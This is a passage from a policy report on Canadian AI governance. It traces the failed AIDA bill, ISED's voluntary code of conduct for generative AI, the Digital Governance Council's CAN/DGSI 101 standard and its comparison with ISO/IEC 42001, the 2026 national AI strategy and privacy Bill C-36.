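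Bianca Wylie of Digital Public, a digital governance firm, rejected the premise of a general AI law. She told the same meeting that harm always depends on context, and that AI in a hospital, a restaurant and a daycare raises different problems. She wanted existing regulators to deal with AI sector by sector. Her argument also applies to a general standard like the council's, which sets the same minimum requirements for a bank and a hospital. Casovan agreed that sectors needed their own rules but thought a common framework would cover systems that those rules missed.

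Other participants used the word "standards" more loosely, so support for "standards" in this debate was not always support for the kind of document that the council writes. In November 2023, Sookman (2023) argued for a central body that "sets standards and policies" and coordinates the work of existing regulators. The Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank, lists "incompatibility with international standards" among the faults Sookman found in the amendments, apparently meaning that they did not match regulation elsewhere.

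The accounting body CPA Canada referred to technical standards work in a footnote to its brief on the bill, which cites the Standards Council of Canada's page on AI and data governance. CPA Canada's main concern was that further debate on AIDA would delay the privacy reforms in the same bill.

It is unclear whether the Digital Governance Council sent the committee its own brief. The council was not on the witness list on 31 October 2023, when Balsillie testified, or at the meeting where Casovan and Wylie appeared.

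### Balsillie's case against the bill

Balsillie had helped launch the council, but he appeared before the committee as the founder of the Centre for Digital Rights. Earlier, while the bill was still at second reading, he had told The Logic that AIDA "just comes out of the blue", and his centre considered it too narrow.

By October he was saying that "AIDA needs to be scrapped completely," according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023). He objected that the act had no independent, expert regulator for automated decision systems. The act also gave people no right to contest decisions made with AI, such as those on insurance, school admissions or credit scores.

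The AI standard could have partly met the second objection, because it requires organizations to plan for appeals and escalation. Balsillie, the council's best-known founder, did not make that argument. He did not mention the council or technical standards in his opening statement, which openparliament.ca reproduces in full. He submitted detailed written amendments, but at the hearing he asked Parliament to drop the act.

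Balsillie testified again on 14 February 2024. In The Hill Times' *AI bill ‘democratically illegitimate’ and litigation ‘likely’ without proper consultations*, he said that the government had relied too heavily on industry and consulted the public too little. He wanted AIDA separated from the rest of Bill C-27 and given a "complete restart". At the meeting with Casovan, Ana Brandusescu, an AI governance researcher at McGill University, had said that ISED could not be trusted both to promote AI and to regulate it, and that it had largely excluded civil society and labour groups when the act was drafted.

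### The end of the bill

Committee members had until 14 March 2024 to propose amendments. The bill had been in committee since 24 April 2023 and was still there when it died at the end of the parliamentary session in January 2025 (openparliament.ca, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*). In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) attribute its death to delay, which they trace to a series of missed opportunities in the government's handling of the act. Because AIDA never received royal assent, the promised consultation on standards and certifications never began.

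## 2023 to 2026: the voluntary code, the revised standard and policy after the bill

ISED intended the voluntary code to be temporary. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) describes it as a "critical bridge" between its launch on 27 September 2023 and AIDA's coming into force. AIDA never came into force, but ISED has kept the code.

### Consultation on the code

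The government opened the consultation in August 2023 with a short paper, reproduced in AGORA's *Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI* (2023). The government wanted companies that followed the code to be able to "transition smoothly" to the rules under AIDA. The paper divided the duties among developers, deployers and operators. All three would have had to make sure that internal and external audits took place before and after a system went into operation.

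According to ISED's *What We Heard*, the department held seven roundtables, received 24 written submissions and heard from 92 groups and individuals in all. Participants could not tell deployers from operators. Some doubted that small companies could manage several lines of defence or red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Others warned that people would confuse a "code of practice" with the codes of practice in the privacy part of Bill C-27.

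ISED changed the draft on each of these points. The final text is a code of conduct, it covers only developers and managers, and its outside audit measure applies only to developers of systems that the public can use.

ISED lists the Digital Governance Council as a participant but does not attribute comments, so it is unclear whether the council put forward its AI standard. Officials probably knew about the council's work, because ISED had heard from the council while preparing the code. Neither the consultation report nor AGORA's copy of the August paper, which may lack footnotes, names the AI standard or any other technical standard.

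### What the signatories promise

ISED (2023) organized the code around six outcomes and 18 measures. A developer builds a generative AI system with general-purpose capabilities, and a manager puts one into operation. For systems available to the public, they have these duties:

| Outcome | Developer | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Risk management framework, sharing of information, outside audit before release | Risk management framework, sharing of information |
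| Safety | Assess foreseeable harms, reduce them, give guidance on proper use | Assess foreseeable harms |
| Fairness and equity | Check training data, test for biased output | None |
| Transparency | Publish the system's capabilities and limits, describe its training data, offer a way to detect its output | Identify systems that people could mistake for humans |
| Human oversight and monitoring | Keep a database of incidents and update the system | Watch for harmful uses, then tell the developer or restrict use |
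| Validity and robustness | Test widely, use red teaming, assess cyber security, benchmark the model | Assess cyber security |

For systems open to the public, developers take on 16 of the measures and managers take on six. For other systems, developers take on 12 and managers five. A company that both builds and runs a public system has to carry out all 18.

Some of the duties of managers and developers complement each other. ISED's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* gives the example of a system that provides inaccurate health advice. The manager is supposed to notice the problem and report it if the developer needs to act. The developer then records the incident and updates the system.

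In June 2026 the code had 46 signatories, including Cohere, IBM, Mastercard, TELUS, CIBC and the research institute Mila. ISED names ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as examples of the systems the code is for, but their developers (OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta) had not signed it. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft took part in the consultation but had not signed it either. The Digital Governance Council had also not signed, although the code is open to industry groups and the Council of Canadian Innovators is a signatory.

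The code mentions standards twice. All signatories commit to "contributing to the development and application of standards", which a company could do by joining one of the institute's technical committees or an international one. Developers also agree to benchmark a model's performance against "recognized standards". The AI standard would be of little use for this, because it sets requirements for how an organization manages AI and contains no test for models.

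ISED does not name a standard anywhere in the code or in the FAQ, which still describes AIDA as a bill before Parliament.

### The guide that cites the AI standard

In March 2025, two months after AIDA died, ISED included the AI standard, CAN/DGSI 101, in a list of a dozen resources at the end of its *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems*. The standard is second on the list, after the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and is the only Canadian document there. The remaining entries come from NIST, the OECD, the EU's AI Office, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the AI Standards Hub and the British government.

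This is a mild citation. ISED introduces the list as resources that "may be of particular interest" to managers, and stresses that the guide as a whole is not a checklist. Elsewhere, ISED suggests that organizations buying AI require vendors to show that they comply with relevant "industry standards", without saying which ones. A buyer following that advice could choose CAN/DGSI 101 from the list and require it in a contract.

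The guide is also useful to more organizations than the code. ISED tells managers they can apply the guide to systems that are not generative, and one of its first examples is software that sorts résumés. An employer using such software has no fairness duties under the code. In the guide, ISED partly fills this gap by suggesting that buyers look at a vendor's bias tests and monitor how the system performs for different demographic groups. The AI standard suits this employer well because it covers purchased tools as well as those built in-house.

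ISED does not explain why it cited the standard in 2025 but not in 2023. The type of document probably made the most difference. A reading list can include outside standards, whereas the code and its FAQ do not cite any. AIDA's failure had also removed one reason for caution, because there was no longer a consultation on standards to prejudge. And by 2025 the council's standard covered generative AI.

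The code's page links only to the FAQ and the managers' guide, and has no similar guide for developers. Even readers of the managers' guide can miss the reference to *CAN/DGSI 101*. *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2026), an analyst's entry on the code in the OECD's policy database, mentions the ISO, NIST, OECD and EU documents on ISED's list but not the Canadian standard. The OECD has a separate entry for the standard in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

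### What changed in the 2025 edition

The edition ISED cited was a few months old. The Standards Council of Canada's *Ethical Design and Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small and Medium Organizations* (2024) gives its publication date as 31 December 2024, although the standard's number includes the year 2025.

The institute had released a draft for public review the previous July. According to the Privacy and Access Council of Canada's *Have Your Say on the Ethical Use of AI* (2024), the draft set minimum requirements for ethics in the use of AI. The published version also covers design, so the committee widened the standard after the review began. A small company that builds its own tool therefore has to address ethical questions before anyone uses it.

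The new edition is for small and medium organizations, which the Standards Council of Canada describes as typically having fewer than 500 employees. They can be companies, government bodies or non-profits, and according to a note, larger organizations may also benefit. The Digital Governance Council's cyber security standard, which ISED's certification program had adopted, has the same audience. This focus also moves the AI standard further from the large federal departments that the directive governs.

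The revised standard now includes generative AI, but it still applies only to machine learning used for automated decisions. If an insurance broker uses a language model to recommend which claims to refuse, the standard covers that use. It apparently doesn't cover the broker's use of the same model to write advertisements, because the model isn't helping to decide anything. The voluntary code's scope depends on what a system is capable of, regardless of whether anyone uses it for decisions.

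The revised standard also offers a process to help organizations align with the OECD's AI principles, NIST's Risk Management Framework and the Treasury Board directive. ISED had said in AIDA's companion document that the act was meant to fit the first two, so the revision made the standard easier for federal officials to use.

The standard is linked to the directive, but the Treasury Board Secretariat's guidance on the directive, up to the assessment page of May 2026, does not cite the standard. A small software company that follows the standard could still benefit when it sells to a department, because it would already have procedures designed with the directive in mind.

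### The international alternative

ISO/IEC 42001 has a wider reach, applying to any organization that develops or uses AI-based products or services, whether or not they make decisions. According to a guide to AI standards on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, it contains requirements for setting up, running and improving an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures through which an organization controls its AI.

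The Standards Council of Canada began preparing for this kind of certification before ISO/IEC 42001 came out in 2023. In May 2022, it started a pilot to work out how assessors should judge AI management systems, according to the Responsible AI Institute's *RAI Institute and Standards Council of Canada Launch First AI Certification Pilot* (2022). Its partner was the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI systems and later signed the voluntary code. The Standards Council has since set up accreditation for firms that certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001. There is also a commercial market, and CanadianSME's *PwC Canada launches groundbreaking AI governance certification to build Trust in AI* announces the accounting firm's service for the standard.

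| | CAN/DGSI 101:2025 | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Small and medium organizations | Any organization that develops or uses AI |
| AI covered | Machine learning for automated decisions, including generative AI | AI products and services in general |
| Link to Canadian rules | Helps users align with the directive | None specific to Canada |
| Federal support | National Standard of Canada; named in ISED's guide | Accreditation of certifiers; named in ISED's guide |

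An organization could use both the Canadian and ISO standards. A small charity that screens grant applications in one province may find the Canadian standard enough and easier to apply, while a company selling software in Europe has more reason to pay for an ISO certificate. The accreditation matters because a federal program to certify AI companies could rely on it from the start. Neither ISED's guide nor its 2026 strategy mentions a certification program for CAN/DGSI 101.

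### Another revision and two specialized standards

The AI standard is due to be revised again. The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Work Program* (2026) lists it as "Under Maintenance", at stage 90.92 since 23 June 2026. This is the International Organization for Standardization's code for a standard that is to be revised.

The program covers July 2026 and gives no dates for a public review of the new text. The 2025 edition remains valid until the institute replaces it. But a department that adopted the standard now would have to decide what to do when the next edition came out, and federal bodies have been slow to move to new editions of the council's identity and cyber security standards.

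The institute has meanwhile written standards for AI in particular settings. Lexpert's *First-of-its-kind standard on AI and machine learning in research* reports the release of CAN/DGSI 128:2025, for research institutions that serve the public. The standard covers AI in their operations and their research, and aims to make its use ethical, transparent and sustainable.

A draft standard on AI in clinical decision support, CAN/DGSI 138, comes from the same technical committee as the AI standard. Its title refers to AI that is "patient-visible and accountable". The Digital Governance Standards Institute scheduled the public review for 5 August to 5 October 2026, one day more than the required 60.

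These two documents partly address Bianca Wylie's objection to general AI rules, that a hospital and a restaurant have different problems. They also give the government more specific texts to cite. It is most likely to cite them in health policy, because the federal AI strategy of June 2026 commits $200 million to a first AI "mission" on health outcomes.

ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes CHARTWatch, the kind of system that a standard on clinical decision support might cover. CHARTWatch monitors patients' data at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto and warns staff hours before someone's condition is likely to worsen. Unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 per cent after the hospital turned it on. However, the strategy does not mention the institute or its draft.

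### The 2026 strategy

The government's main concern in its strategy, *AI for All*, is that too few Canadians use AI. About 12 per cent of businesses use it, as do about 8 per cent of small and medium businesses. ISED wants the overall rate to reach 60 per cent by 2034. It attributes much of the problem to a lack of trust and knowledge, and the strategy includes money, training and online tools to help smaller companies start using AI.

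The strategy does not name CAN/DGSI 101, the council or its institute. The standard covers the responsible use of AI by small and medium organizations, so it would seem to suit this plan, and ISED had recommended it to managers only 15 months earlier. The strategy does not cite any standard by number, so perhaps it was not meant to go into that much detail.

But ISED does single out one standard, promising to promote what it calls the world's first national standard on accessible and equitable AI, published in 2025. This appears to be Accessibility Standards Canada's CAN-ASC-6.2:2025, *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. As with the accessibility standard that Treasury Board officials proposed adding to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the government was promoting a federal body's work in an area where it already had legal duties.

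Two commitments in the strategy could still involve the Digital Governance Council. The first is renewed funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI program, to support Canadian standards work, influence international standards and develop testing and certification. ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* page already lists the Standards Council as a partner, alongside research institutes and industry clusters, but not the Digital Governance Council. Since the Standards Council accredits the institute, the institute could receive some of the work indirectly. CPA Ontario, the province's accounting body, sees the funding mainly as a way to keep Canada in line with other countries, an aim that would favour ISO/IEC 42001.

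The other commitment is a Canada Trusted AI Certification program to help people identify trustworthy AI products. The program needs criteria, as CyberSecure Canada did, and ISED has not said in the strategy where they will come from. The AI standard is not an obvious choice because it applies to organizations, and a well-run organization can still sell a poor product. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limitation, so the government may need product tests whichever management standard it prefers.

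The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Building Trust through Governance* calls the program "proposed" and says it should require UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment.

The government has also appointed new advisers. Nichols (2026) reported in October, in *Federal government launches new national AI council*, that the council has 13 members, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Sanja Fidler. Neither Jansa nor Balsillie is a member.

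### The new privacy bill

The strategy contains plans for privacy and online safety laws but no replacement for AIDA. The privacy bill, C-36, reached Parliament on 15 June 2026. The law firm Miller Thomson describes it as mainly a privacy reform, unlike Bill C-27, but says its provisions on automated decision systems will affect companies using AI. Rijo (2026) wrote in September, in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, that the bill's fate depended on the fall session.

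Unlike AIDA, Bill C-36 would create a formal way to recognize outside rules. The Department of Justice Canada says a new Privacy and Consumer Data Division would approve codes of practice and certification programs. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, an approved code would have to give people protection substantially equivalent to the act's. As was planned for AIDA, officials would choose what to recognize only after the bill passed.

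The AI standard is unlikely to qualify as a code of practice on its own. Osler's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026) lists automated decision systems as one of many subjects in the bill, along with consent, children's information, security breaches and the right to have data deleted. The standard might supply the part of a certification program that deals with automated decisions. The Digital Governance Standards Institute is also developing CAN/DGSI 133, a privacy standard on consent and data mobility, which is closer to the bill's main subject. It opened the draft for public review five weeks after the government introduced the bill.
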